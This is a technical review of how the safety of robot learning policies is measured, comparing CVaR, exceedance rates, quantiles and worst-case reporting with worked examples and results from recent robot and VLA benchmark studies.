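Early methods for training under a CVaR constraint estimated the tail by sampling. According to Kim and Oh's *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023), such estimates can become less accurate when the robot's state has many dimensions. Newer methods train a critic, a network that predicts future cost, to output the whole distribution of that cost instead of its average. Kim and Oh write that two of these methods, including their own, led to fewer violations than training on expected cost.

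The other was Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. Despite its name, WCSAC constrains CVaR and not the maximum. It keeps the Lagrangian from expected-cost training but puts the critic's estimate of CVaR where the mean used to be. The original version models future cost as a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, for which

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha} = \mu + \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha}\,\sigma ,$$

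where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At α = 0.1 this is μ + 1.755σ. The shortcut is risky for lopsided costs. Policy A, which costs 100 in a tenth of its rollouts and 0 otherwise, has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so the formula gives about 63 when the true figure is 100. A 2023 version of WCSAC learns the quantiles of future cost and averages the highest of them, which avoids the Gaussian assumption.

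Training on the tail makes a policy more cautious and somewhat worse at its task. In *Risk-sensitive Actor-free Policy via Convex Optimization*, Zhang and Sjölund (2023) trained a controller for a pair of water tanks at α = 0.1. The controller kept the water further from the critical level and, as a result, slightly further from its target.

Too much caution can also prevent learning. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this in a simulated maze with two routes to a goal. The long route always costs 4. The short one costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present. With a guard in 15% of rollouts, the short route has a mean cost of 4.7, within the budget of 5, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 20. An algorithm that constrained the mean chose the short route in all ten training runs. WCSAC learned the long route in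 only six. McCarthy and colleagues attribute the failures to conservative exploration, in which the agent overestimates the cost of the long route and takes neither.

Their own method, ORAC, keeps WCSAC's constraint but explores with a separate, more optimistic policy. It trains several critics and, while collecting data, favours actions whose reward might be higher, or tail cost lower, than the critics predict on average. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs. When the guard appeared in only 10% of rollouts, ORAC found the route in eight of ten runs and WCSAC in three.

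Unusually, McCarthy and colleagues also published the tail cost of their finished policies. They ran each policy for 100 rollouts of at most 400 steps on two modified Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a budget of 10, and reported CVaR at 0.5 and 0.25. Their formulas switch between tail mass and confidence level, but the subscripts on the results must be tail masses, because the figures at 0.25 are always higher than those at 0.5.

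### Why the training figure is not the test figure

A policy that satisfied a CVaR constraint in training may still fail a CVaR test. Tetteh and Fleming describe the training and evaluation quantities as related but not interchangeable.

One reason is discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Tetteh and Fleming use for their own critics, a violation 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.0066. A robot that violates a rule at every one of 1,000 steps has an episodic cost of 1,000 but a discounted cost of about 100. A budget of 25 is therefore a different requirement for episodic cost than for discounted cost.

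The critic also predicts cost from the current state onwards, so it leaves out cost the robot has already incurred and measures only the uncertainty that remains once the robot can see where it is. Suppose policy A's costly rollouts all occur in one recognisable layout. Ignoring discounting, a perfect critic puts the CVaR at 100 in that layout and at 0 in all others, because the layout determines the cost. The average of these values over starting states is 10, which is the mean cost, whereas the CVaR of complete rollouts is 100.

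A constraint that held separately in every state would expose the bad layout. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, states WCSAC's constraint this way, but the training objective, as McCarthy and colleagues write it, averages the penalty over states and applies a single multiplier λ.

Finally, the critic may be wrong. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, point out that WCSAC adjusts λ according to the critic's estimate of the tail. If the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak to correct the policy. Their method updates λ from the costs of completed episodes, though they report only the mean in their main results. An evaluator cannot rely on the training objective in any of these methods. Tetteh and Fleming tested WCSAC on complete rollouts and found it tail-safe in two of four running tasks.

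### Choosing the tail mass

The most obvious weakness of CVaR is that the axioms do not determine α, and the choice can decide whether a policy passes. On one of McCarthy and colleagues' navigation tasks, the ORAC policies trained at α = 0.5 have an average CVaR of 8.9 at that level and 12.4 at α = 0.25, so they meet a budget of 10 at the first level but exceed it at the second.

The adversary's limit helps an evaluator choose α. If the evaluator thinks difficult conditions could be up to ten times as common in deployment as in the test, that is a reason to choose 0.1. Smaller values guard against larger shifts but leave fewer rollouts in the tail, so the estimate is less stable.

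Evaluators can also publish CVaR at several levels, or plot it for every α. If one policy's curve is never above another's, the first policy is at least as safe by every measure that satisfies the six axioms, because each such measure is a weighted average of points on the curve. Policy B's curve is flat at 10 and policy A's is never below 10, so B is at least as safe by all these measures. When two curves cross, the ranking depends on α, so the evaluator should choose α before seeing the results.

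### Counts, money and frequency

Majumdar and Pavone's deposit makes sense for costs in money, but most robot benchmarks count violations. Averaging counts assumes that 60 violations are twice as bad as 30. Suppose that policy X commits 60 violations in each of five rollouts out of 100, policy Y commits 25 in each of ten, and neither commits any in the rest. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is 30 for X and 25 for Y. If most of the damage happens in the first few contacts, so that harm grows with the square root of the count, the CVaR of harm is 3.9 for X and 5.0 for Y, which makes X the safer policy.

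The mean has the same weakness, but a quantile does not, because rescaling the costs leaves their order unchanged. Pricing each kind of violation in money would answer the objection, and Majumdar and Pavone suggest that monetary costs could also help design insurance for robots.

CVaR also combines how often failures happen and how severe they are into one number. For example, suppose three policies each have zero cost in most of 100 rollouts, but the first has a cost of 50 in ten of them, the second a cost of 100 in five, and the third a cost of 500 in one. All three have a mean of 5 and a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.1. Neither measure would therefore distinguish ten broken plates from one house fire if their total costs were equal, though a householder would hardly consider them the same result.

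Reporting the exceedance rate (the share of rollouts with any violation) beside CVaR distinguishes the three policies and adds only one number for each. Their rates are 10%, 5% and 1%. As long as the rate is no larger than α, a reader can multiply CVaR by α and divide by the rate to recover the average cost of a rollout with a violation. For the policy with one such rollout in 100, this gives 0.1 × 50 / 0.01 = 500.

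## The case for quantiles and exceedance rates

Many evaluators would put the exceedance rate first. They think a safety report should state how often a policy exceeds a limit, or what cost 90% or 99% of its rollouts stay within. Collision rates and unsafe rates are exceedance rates, and both are now common in evaluations of VLA policies.

### One requirement in two forms

A buyer might insist that at most 5% of rollouts cost more than 25, or that the 95% quantile be no higher than 25. Both demands accept exactly the same policies:

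$$\Pr(C > \ell) \le \alpha \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \mathrm{VaR}_{\alpha}(C) \le \ell .$$

The proof follows from the definition of VaR as the lowest cost x at which F(x), the share of rollouts that cost at most x, reaches 1 − α. If at most a share α of rollouts cost more than ℓ, then F(ℓ) is at least 1 − α, so VaR is at most ℓ. Conversely, if VaR is at most ℓ, then F(ℓ) is at least 1 − α because F never decreases, so at most a share α of rollouts cost more than ℓ. Vincent and colleagues therefore offer two equivalent tests of such a chance constraint, comparing a quantile with the limit or counting violations.

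*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) gives each cost its own budget and its own allowed probability of violation, so a designer can set a separate chance constraint for each kind of harm. For example, a household robot might be allowed to scrape furniture in 5% of rollouts but to touch a person in only 0.01%. The policy may also depend on what happened earlier in the rollout, since a robot that has used 24 of the 25 units in its budget has reason to move more carefully than one that has used none.

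Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on the mean cost cannot guarantee any target for the probability of going over budget. For example, a policy that costs 26 in 96% of rollouts and 1 in the rest meets a mean budget of 25, but exceeds 25 in almost every rollout.

The exceedance rate is still a mean, but of a different cost, which is 1 if the rollout goes over the limit and 0 otherwise. An algorithm for expected-cost constraints can therefore, in principle, enforce a chance constraint. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, explain why this works poorly when the allowed rate is low. If only one rollout in 100 goes over the limit, the algorithm gets almost no information about how close the other 99 came.

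They replace the count with a condition on the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost. By Cantelli's inequality, for any distribution with μ below ℓ,

$$\Pr(C > \ell) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + (\ell - \mu)^2}.$$

At α = 0.1, the right-hand side is small enough when μ + 3σ ≤ ℓ. Every rollout now contributes to the estimate, and theirs was the only method that reliably met the chance constraint in all three benchmark environments. However, the condition can reject policies that satisfy the chance constraint. Policy A costs 100 in a tenth of its rollouts and nothing otherwise. It satisfies the chance constraint for a limit of 25, because exactly 10% of its rollouts exceed that limit. But its μ + 3σ is 100, so the Cantelli condition rejects it, as a CVaR constraint would.

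When a single unsafe step counts as failure, designers can also use the expected number of unsafe steps in a rollout as a substitute for the probability of failure. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns humanoid and aerial robots, starts from this expected number. If it is at most 0.05, at most 5% of rollouts can contain an unsafe step, since each such rollout contributes at least one. But a policy can exceed this limit and still fail in fewer than 5% of rollouts. For example, a policy that takes 30 unsafe steps in 1% of its rollouts and none in the other 99% averages 0.3 per rollout, six times the limit.

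### What a rate has in its favour

A householder can understand "one delivery in 100 ends in a collision" without knowing how the software assigns step costs or what a tail mass is. Anyone with video of the rollouts and an agreed definition of a collision can check the figure by counting. The householder can also easily work out how often to expect a collision. A robot that makes 20 deliveries a day will collide about once every five days, if conditions match those of the test.

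Exceedance rates and quantiles are also hard to distort with one wildly wrong value. Suppose a simulator error adds a million to the cost of one rollout in 100. The mean rises by 10,000, and CVaR at α = 0.1 by about 100,000. The share of rollouts above 25 rises by one percentage point at most. This matters in practice for simulated contact forces because, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge, their magnitudes depend partly on the physics engine.

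Sarykalin and colleagues consider VaR's insensitivity to extreme values an advantage when the tail is poorly modelled, and a danger when it hides a small chance of enormous loss. An evaluator cannot always tell which situation applies. A one-in-a-million chance of a trillion-unit cost would add a million to the mean, but an ordinary test would almost certainly miss it. An upper confidence bound on the mean or CVaR therefore requires some assumption about the largest costs, while a bound on VaR does not. A chance constraint avoids the problem because it does not limit how bad the permitted violations are. VaR is also not subadditive, so evaluators cannot safely add up the figures for separate subtasks.

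When a harm either happens or does not, an exceedance rate loses no information by leaving out severity. Let the cost be 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of a collision. The mean is p, and CVaR is p/α or 1, whichever is smaller. The rate p fully describes the distribution of this cost, but CVaR can lose information. At α = 0.1, a policy that collides in 15% of rollouts and one that collides in 45% both have a CVaR of 1.

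### Collision rates in cluttered rooms

In *RoboPRO*, Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) tested three VLA policies on 80 household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, with 1,600 rollouts per policy in tidy scenes and 1,600 among obstacles. The collision rate rose from 15% in tidy scenes to 45% in cluttered ones for π0, from 12% to 32% for π0.5, and from 9% to 39% for X-VLA. Nearly all of the increase came from hitting loose objects, not furniture.

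A collision rate depends on what counts as a collision. Li and colleagues criticise benchmarks that flag any contact, because they count nudging a cup by 2 millimetres the same as sweeping it off the table. In RoboPRO, a collision means that a non-target object moves by more than 1 centimetre or turns by more than 0.1 radians, or that the robot presses on fixed furniture with a sustained force above 10 newtons. This definition excludes trivial contacts, but it still counts pushing a cup 2 centimetres the same as breaking it.

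Evaluators can split a rate between successful and failed rollouts without further measurement. Li and colleagues also report how often a policy succeeds without a collision. In clutter, π0.5 completed the task in 61% of rollouts but in only 48% without a collision, so 13% of rollouts were unsafe successes. Its collision rate rose from 19% on single skills to 32% when it chained several. The same subtraction shows that this increase came from failed rollouts. Failures with a collision grew from 10% to 23% of rollouts, while unsafe successes stayed at 9%. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) makes the same split for contact by robots that navigate by verbal instructions.

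### Unsafe rates in SafeVLA-Bench

SafeVLA-Bench is the widest survey of unsafe rates so far. Fan and colleagues scored rollouts from two existing benchmarks without altering the tasks. They ran 18 policies on LIBERO, which has four suites of tabletop tasks, with 200 rollouts per policy in each suite. They also ran nine policies on the kitchen tasks of RoboCasa-365, with 900 rollouts per policy.

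A rollout is unsafe if it breaks any of up to eight rules. These limit, among other things, the robot's joint torque, contact force (200 newtons), the displacement of bystander objects (5 millimetres) and the tilt of a carried object (15 degrees). Fan and colleagues took the limits from safety standards, hardware specifications and similar references, not from the policies' own behaviour. They switch off rules that don't suit a task, such as the tilt limit when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

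Fifteen of the LIBERO policies succeed in more than 90% of rollouts, and between 18% and 28% of their rollouts are unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, between 38% and 56% of the successful rollouts are unsafe, depending on the policy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has the highest success rate there, 82%, but half of its rollouts are unsafe and it ranks sixth of nine on safety.

The task itself may cause some of these violations. When the robot has to move an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful rollout of every policy breaks a rule. Either the policies share a flaw or the task can't be done within the limits, and we can't tell which from the rate.

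Fan and colleagues also measured how long violations last, and the results favour counting unsafe rollouts over adding up violating steps. On LIBERO, the typical force violation lasts one control step, a twentieth of a second, whereas a displaced object typically stays displaced for 42 steps. A cost of 1 per violating step would total 1 for a brief 500-newton blow and 42 for a salt shaker pushed 6 millimetres, while an unsafe rate would at least count each of them once.

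### Adding severity to a rate

Counting each of them once is also the main objection to a rate, since it ignores the difference between 201 and 500 newtons. Fan and colleagues' severity score, the Violation Severity Index, measures how far past its limit each violation went. For the force rule, a rollout whose peak force is f newtons has a depth of

$$\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\max(0,\ f-200)}{400-200}\right).$$

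A peak of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 newtons scores 0.5, and 400 newtons or more scores 1. The other measured quantities have similar scales, most of which also reach 1 at twice the limit. Any collision of the robot's arm with itself scores 1. The index is the mean of the highest violation score from each rollout, with safe rollouts counted as 0.

The index therefore measures the worst moment within each rollout but does not single out the worst rollouts. It equals the unsafe rate multiplied by the mean depth of the unsafe rollouts. A policy with a depth of 1 in a tenth of its rollouts and 0 in the rest has an index of 0.1, as does a policy with a depth of 0.1 in every rollout, but their CVaRs at α = 0.1 are 1 and 0.1 respectively. Readers cannot recover the tail from the published figures. Dividing the index by α gives an upper bound on CVaR, but at α = 0.1 this bound is above 1, the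 highest possible score, for all 27 sets of results.

Even so, the index can disagree with the rates, as four of the LIBERO policies show. The last column divides the index by the unsafe rate.

| Policy | Success | Unsafe rollouts | Unsafe successes | Severity index | Mean depth when unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B | 69.4% | 22.6% | 10.8% | 0.174 | 0.77 |
| π0-FAST | 86.6% | 28.2% | 15.0% | 0.214 | 0.76 |
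| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 24.0% | 0.169 | 0.60 |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 18.0% | 17.0% | 0.104 | 0.58 |

OpenVLA-7B has the lowest rate of unsafe successes of all 18 policies but the third-worst severity index. Much of this contrast arises because the policy often fails, and the rate of unsafe successes doesn't count unsafe failures. In one suite, 14.5% of its rollouts were unsafe, but none of its successes were. Ranking policies by unsafe successes alone therefore favors policies that fail often.

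The comparison with GR00T-N1.7 avoids this problem because it can use the unsafe rate over all rollouts. OpenVLA-7B breaks a rule in 22.6% of rollouts, compared with 28.0% for GR00T-N1.7, but its violations are more severe and its index is slightly higher. A buyer who cares about frequency and one who cares about average severity could reasonably choose different policies.

Reporting the rate at several limits also shows severity, without requiring a severity scale. Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with force limits of 100, 200 and 500 newtons. The average unsafe rate was 39%, 22% and 13% on LIBERO, and 74%, 51% and 23% on RoboCasa-365. When they raised the limit to 500 newtons, the safest policy changed in all five suites. An unsafe rate therefore means little without its limit, and evaluators should fix the limit before they compare policies.

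With enough cost limits, the exceedance rates describe the whole distribution. If costs are whole numbers, the mean is the sum of the exceedance rates at limits of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

### A driving study with two limits

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) report exceedance rates at two limits for simulated cars. They asked whether CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase, could make a driving policy safer. One group of policies trained with the usual Lagrangian limit on mean cost, with a budget of 25. The other group trained with the same limit but also received a small reward when the camera image resembled descriptions of safe driving. CLIP also helped adjust the Lagrangian's penalty, but its effect there was negligible.

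In the study, a rollout is a violation if its episodic cost exceeds the budget of 25, and a catastrophe if it exceeds 100, four times the budget. A catastrophe is therefore a large accumulated cost, not necessarily a violent crash. A collision does not end the rollout, so the cost can keep growing afterwards.

| Setting | Rollouts per group | Cost above 25, without → with CLIP | Cost above 100, without → with CLIP | Mean cost, without → with CLIP |
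|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 150 | 18.0% → 38.7% | 14.0% → 32.7% | 81.0 → 194.7 |
| Medium | 250 | 32.8% → 36.0% | 26.0% → 28.0% | 176.4 → 129.9 |
| Hard | 500 | 39.2% → 26.0% | 31.6% → 19.4% | 149.8 → 105.1 |

The catastrophe rate more than doubled in the easy setting, which has light traffic and small maps, and fell by 12.2 percentage points in the hard one. The 95% intervals for both changes exclude zero, but the easy result comes from only three training runs per group. When Tetteh and Fleming repeated the CLIP training for the hard setting with five runs, the catastrophe rate was 27.6% instead of 19.4%, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

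The second limit, 100, shows that most violations were not near misses, since in every group about three quarters or more of the rollouts that went over budget also went over 100. More than 10% of rollouts cost over 100 in all six cases, so the 90% quantile in each is also above 100, at least four times the budget.

In the medium setting, the mean cost fell by about a quarter while both rates rose slightly. The mean therefore shows an improvement that the rates do not, although the rise in the catastrophe rate is well within the noise, with an interval from −8.8 to +14.0 points.

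Part of the improvement in the hard setting also seems to come from cars that avoided accidents by hardly driving. With CLIP, 28.6% of rollouts had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5.2% without it. If we exclude these rollouts, the catastrophe rate is about 27% with CLIP and 33% without it, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 6. This adjustment is rough, since nobody knows how the passive cars would have fared had they driven.

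Any measure of cost rewards inactivity, but a rate makes the problem easy to check, because an evaluator can count the passive rollouts separately. Fan and colleagues checked SafeVLA-Bench for safe failures in which the robot never touched anything, and found none in 70 of 81 combinations of policy and task suite. In the other 11, such rollouts made up at most 7.2% of the safe failures, so inactivity explains little of the safety they report.

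## The case for reporting the worst case

A 1% exceedance rate may be acceptable if each failure scratches a table leg, but it is much harder to accept if each failure crushes a hand or starts a house fire, because safe rollouts don't undo that harm. People who prioritize the worst case therefore want to know the most harmful thing a policy does.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) note in *Sauté RL* that a 0.99 probability of landing safely may not be enough for an aircraft. They also show that limiting the mean cost can favour some starting positions at the expense of others. In their simulated double pendulum, two methods that limit the mean learned to minimise safety cost from some starting positions and to prioritise the task from others. The mean met the budget, but that would be of little use to someone whose robot always started from a neglected position.

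### Four meanings of "worst case"

The largest possible cost depends on the policy and its environment, not on the test. Sampling alone can't rule out that a policy will reach the highest cost the task allows.

The sample maximum is only the largest cost that the evaluator happened to see, as in the ratio between SafeVLA's costliest rollout and FLaRe's.

When engineers train the same method several times, the worst training seed is the one that yields the least safe policy. Each seed's score is often an average. Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe on a task only if every training seed produces a policy whose CVaR is within budget, so they apply a worst-case rule to tail averages.

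The worst scene is the layout in which the policy does worst, usually judged by its failure rate over several rollouts there. *Uncovering and Mitigating Positional Blind Spots in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows a VLA policy that succeeds with an irrelevant object at one spot on the table and fails when only that object is moved to another. The positions that cause failure form a connected region. The experiment measured task failure, but if safety costs follow the same pattern, a robot with a low overall failure rate could fail regularly in a home where a vase stands in the wrong place.

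### Keeping every rollout within budget

Some designers try to build worst-case safety into the policy by imposing an almost-sure constraint, Pr(C ≤ d) = 1. This is a chance constraint with the allowed probability of violation set to zero. A policy that satisfies it is also tail-safe at every α.

In Sauté RL, the policy observes how much of its budget remains. If z is the unspent share, then

$$z_0 = 1, \qquad z_{t+1} = z_t - \frac{c_t}{d} .$$

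With a budget of 25, a robot that has incurred a cost of 20 has z = 0.2, the fraction of its budget left, and can learn to be more careful than it was at the start. Since costs are never negative, a rollout that goes over budget stays over. Training replaces the task reward with a fixed penalty at every step where z is below zero. Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy of finite cost satisfies the almost-sure constraint. In practice the penalty has to be finite. On the double pendulum, raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of extreme rollouts, but some reappeared at penalties of 10,000 and above, probably for numerical reasons.

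The Sauté experiments used five training seeds and 100 test rollouts per seed. On a pendulum swing-up task, every Sauté rollout stayed within budget under each of three training algorithms, while methods that limit the mean cost sometimes exceeded it. On a harder navigation task, a few Sauté rollouts also exceeded the budget.

Sootla and colleagues describe the pendulum policies as safe with probability one, but 500 rollouts that stayed within budget can't establish that. If each of the five policies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going over budget on any rollout, there would still be a 61% chance that all 500 stayed within it.

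The design does not work on every task. Tetteh and Fleming tried four combinations of budget and penalty on a navigation task crowded with hazards. As they tightened the constraint, the robot stopped making progress, but its worst rollouts remained far over budget.

One possible reason is that the penalty is the same for a small breach as for a large one. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) object in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* that such a penalty gives the policy little guidance on how to reduce a breach. They instead limit the expected excess, E[max(C − d, 0)], which is zero only if no rollout goes over budget. They allow a small tolerance because exactly zero may be unattainable.

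They compared this constraint with a limit on the mean in a simulated car task with a budget of 25, using 5,000 test rollouts per method. Policies trained specifically for that budget exceeded it in 0.7% of rollouts under the excess constraint and in 32.6% under the mean constraint. The stricter constraint lowered the average task reward from 36.8 to 30.1. Its guarantee did not hold, but the breaches were rare and fairly small, with an average cost of 33.3 in the rollouts that exceeded the budget.

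Optimizing a policy under a strict worst-case limit is also computationally hard. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires that the running cost never exceed the budget, and proves that finding any non-trivial approximately optimal policy under this rule is NP-hard, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. Its efficient algorithms let the cost exceed the budget by a small margin.

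### More testing makes a policy look worse

The sample maximum depends on how many rollouts the evaluator runs. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that all n of them cost at most x is

$$\Pr\big(C_{(n)} \le x\big) = F(x)^n ,$$

which shrinks as n grows unless F(x) is 0 or 1. A failure with probability p therefore appears at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of failure per rollout | Seen in 20 rollouts | Seen in 100 | Seen in 500 |
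|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 39% |

Suppose a policy has an episodic cost of 100 in 1% of rollouts and zero in the rest. Its expected sample maximum is 18 after 20 rollouts, 63 after 100 and 99 after 500. A developer who runs 500 rollouts will probably publish a much worse figure than one who runs 20, even though the policy is the same. Maxima from different numbers of rollouts are therefore not comparable, and a safety standard based on them would reward developers for testing less.

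Fixing n in advance removes that incentive. An evaluator who already has 500 rollouts for one policy and 100 for another can average the maximum over random subsets of 100 from the larger set. If only one of the 500 was costly, it appears in a fifth of the subsets. The dependence on n can even be useful, because when n is known, the maximum can serve as an upper confidence bound on a quantile.

Some published measures specify their sample size. *RedVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which places hazards in a robot's path, defines ASR@K as the share of cases in which at least one of K independent trials produces the targeted violation. A hazard that causes a violation in 20% of trials has an 89% chance of causing at least one in ten trials, so a reader needs to know K to interpret the figure.

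### Requiring every training seed to pass

The same arithmetic applies to training seeds. If each seed has a 0.8 probability of yielding a tail-safe policy, three seeds all pass with probability 0.8³ = 0.51, and five with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. A method can thus fail the rule simply because its developers trained it on more seeds.

This may have happened in Tetteh and Fleming's tests on Walker2d, a task with a two-legged running robot. They trained their own method, OQ-SAC, with five seeds. Four passed and the fifth had a CVaR of 28.3, above the budget of 25, so the method failed. SAC-Lagrangian, a standard method that limits mean cost, passed with three seeds. If they had picked three of their five OQ-SAC seeds at random, the method would have passed with probability 0.4.

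The rule still makes sense for a buyer who will receive one trained policy and can't test it first. But a comparison of methods should use the same number of seeds for each method, or report how many seeds were run and how many passed.

### The car in the garage

Majumdar and Pavone object to using the worst case because a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". Sootla and colleagues concede that an almost-sure constraint can be too restrictive for some applications. Majumdar and Pavone do accept worst-case assessment in some low-level control tasks, such as following a set trajectory.

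The objection is sound when designers choose a policy by minimising its worst possible cost, but evaluators can report a worst case without optimising it. A car maker could publish the most serious crash in a million test miles, alongside the crash rate, without making the car too cautious to be useful. Publishing the worst case does put some pressure on designers to make the robot overly cautious, so the report should also include task success.

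A sample maximum also identifies a rollout that engineers can examine. Tetteh and Fleming number their evaluation seeds, so anyone with the policy and simulator should be able to replay the worst rollout. They also plotted how cost built up in 40 rollouts per task. In navigation, the four highest-cost rollouts accumulated violations over much of their length, which suggests that the robot lingered in hazards or kept returning to them. An engineer would look for a different fault if the whole cost came from one brief collision.

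### Searching for failures

Random testing finds rare failures slowly, so some researchers search for them deliberately. RedVLA begins with an ordinary rollout, places a dangerous or fragile object where the robot's gripper is likely to pass, and runs the policy again. If no violation occurs, it moves the object towards the closest point on the gripper's path, or towards where the gripper closed, and repeats. The task must remain feasible throughout.

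The search produced the targeted violation within ten such steps in 64.9% of trials for OpenVLA, the lowest rate among six VLA models, and in 95.5% for π0.5, the highest. OpenVLA is also weak at the original tasks, which probably explains part of its apparent safety.

The result of a worst-case search depends on what the search is allowed to change. An unrestricted search could wall off the target object and make every policy fail. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) therefore excludes maximally adversarial environments and collects varied failures. *Eva-VLA* (2025) looks for a distribution of damaging conditions instead of a single worst point.

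*STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the starting scene and the robot's actions fixed and searches over possible futures. It uses a video world model, a neural network that generates the camera images likely to follow a given sequence of actions. The model turns random noise into video, and different noise gives a different future. For example, an open bag dropped from a height may spill in one video and stay intact in another.

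StressDream adjusts the noise step by step until a vision-language model classifies the video as matching a written description, such as "the coffee beans spill". A second objective keeps the noise statistically similar to the world model's training noise, because otherwise the search can produce impossible futures.

Seo and colleagues checked this on a simple simulated car whose steering reverses at random in 20% of steps. They knew the true dynamics, so they could work out which of 5,000 action sequences could end in failure. StressDream identified most of the dangerous sequences and raised few false alarms. Without the second objective, it often predicted impossible failures.

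They then took 100 action sequences that had failed on a real robot arm. The world model predicted 54% of these failures without steering and 94% with it. Recall does not count false alarms, which is why the car experiment matters. The method also requires someone to describe the failure in advance, and "plausible" means plausible according to the world model. A driving model that had not been trained on collisions could not generate them even with steering.

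In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead choose test conditions to predict a policy's performance under every combination of object position, table height and camera viewpoint, using few trials on a real arm. After 30 random trials, they fit a statistical model to the scores and use it to select the condition whose result should be most informative. They then run that trial, update the model and repeat.

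To check the method, they ran all 2,331 valid combinations across three tasks, at about a minute each, and then simulated shorter tests from the stored results. Active selection typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy that random selection reached in 100. Performance was most sensitive to object position and least sensitive to table height. The scores measure task progress, not safety cost, but the same procedure could map costs. It might not find the highest cost, because it is unlikely to test a region again once the model predicts with little uncertainty that the region is bad.

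Finding a failure by search proves that it can happen under the conditions tested or, for StressDream, that the world model predicts that it can. It doesn't show how often the failure will happen, because the search selects conditions for their results, not how common they are. RedVLA's 95.5% is the violation rate after the search has positioned the hazard. That rate would be the same whether such a position occurs in one kitchen in ten or one in a million. To estimate a frequency, evaluators need to know how much more likely the search made each condition, as they do in reweighted sampling.

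A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety, since a longer or better search might find one, so reports should state the number of attempts, as they should for a sample maximum. But a single confirmed failure can be enough to act on. An operator who learns that a robot will tip a pan of hot oil when the handle points towards it can keep the robot away from the stove without knowing how often handles point that way.

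## Whether the choice of measure changes which policies look safe

The arguments over the four measures matter little in practice unless the choice of measure changes which policies evaluators accept or reject. Checking this requires at least two measures computed from the same rollouts, which few evaluations publish. Tetteh and Fleming computed the mean and CVaR for the policies in their main comparisons, and the two measures sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

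Tetteh and Fleming used nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the five navigation tasks, a small simulated robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object among hazards. In the four locomotion tasks, a simulated legged robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. Each trained policy completed 100 rollouts of at most 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25 and α = 0.1. The table gives return (total task reward), mean cost and CVaR, averaged over three training seeds, or five for OQ-SAC on Walker2d. OQ-SAC is their own method and penalises predicted tail cost. The two Lagrangian methods limit mean cost.

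| Task | OQ-SAC: return / mean / CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian: return / mean / CVaR | PPO-Lagrangian: return / mean / CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2868 / 0 / 0 | 3255 / 308 / 597 | 3146 / 548 / 581 |
| Hopper | 877 / 0.1 / 1.0 | 1164 / 70 / 97 | 517 / 7.5 / 18 |
| Ant | 2656 / 0.9 / 0.9 | 2909 / 2.9 / 6.1 | 171 / 4.1 / 15 |
| Walker2d | 1617 / 2.4 / 10.7 | 1273 / 1.6 / 6.8 | 551 / 52 / 54 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 / 58 / 358 | −0.2 / 55 / 475 | 5.5 / 90 / 297 |
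| PointButton1 | 1.2 / 99 / 397 | −2.6 / 45 / 245 | 7.0 / 71 / 242 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 / 88 / 468 | −0.3 / 49 / 331 | 4.0 / 143 / 419 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 / 20 / 204 | 0.0 / 8 / 76 | 0.6 / 49 / 396 |

Returns reach the thousands in locomotion tasks but only the tens in navigation tasks. *SB-TRPO* (2025) explains that the goal tasks reward the robot for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, and that the total can turn negative if the robot moves away. A return near zero therefore means the robot made little or no net progress.

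### Policies that pass on the mean and fail on the tail

The ninth task, PointGoal1, has results for five standard methods, all of which limit the mean. PPO-Lagrangian has four training seeds here and the others have three.

| Method on PointGoal1 | Return | Mean cost | CVaR at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
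| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO has a mean cost within the budget, but its CVaR is 5.6 times the budget and its return is about a ninth of the best methods' return. The three methods that do the task well already exceed the budget on mean cost, so an evaluator would reject them without looking at the tail.

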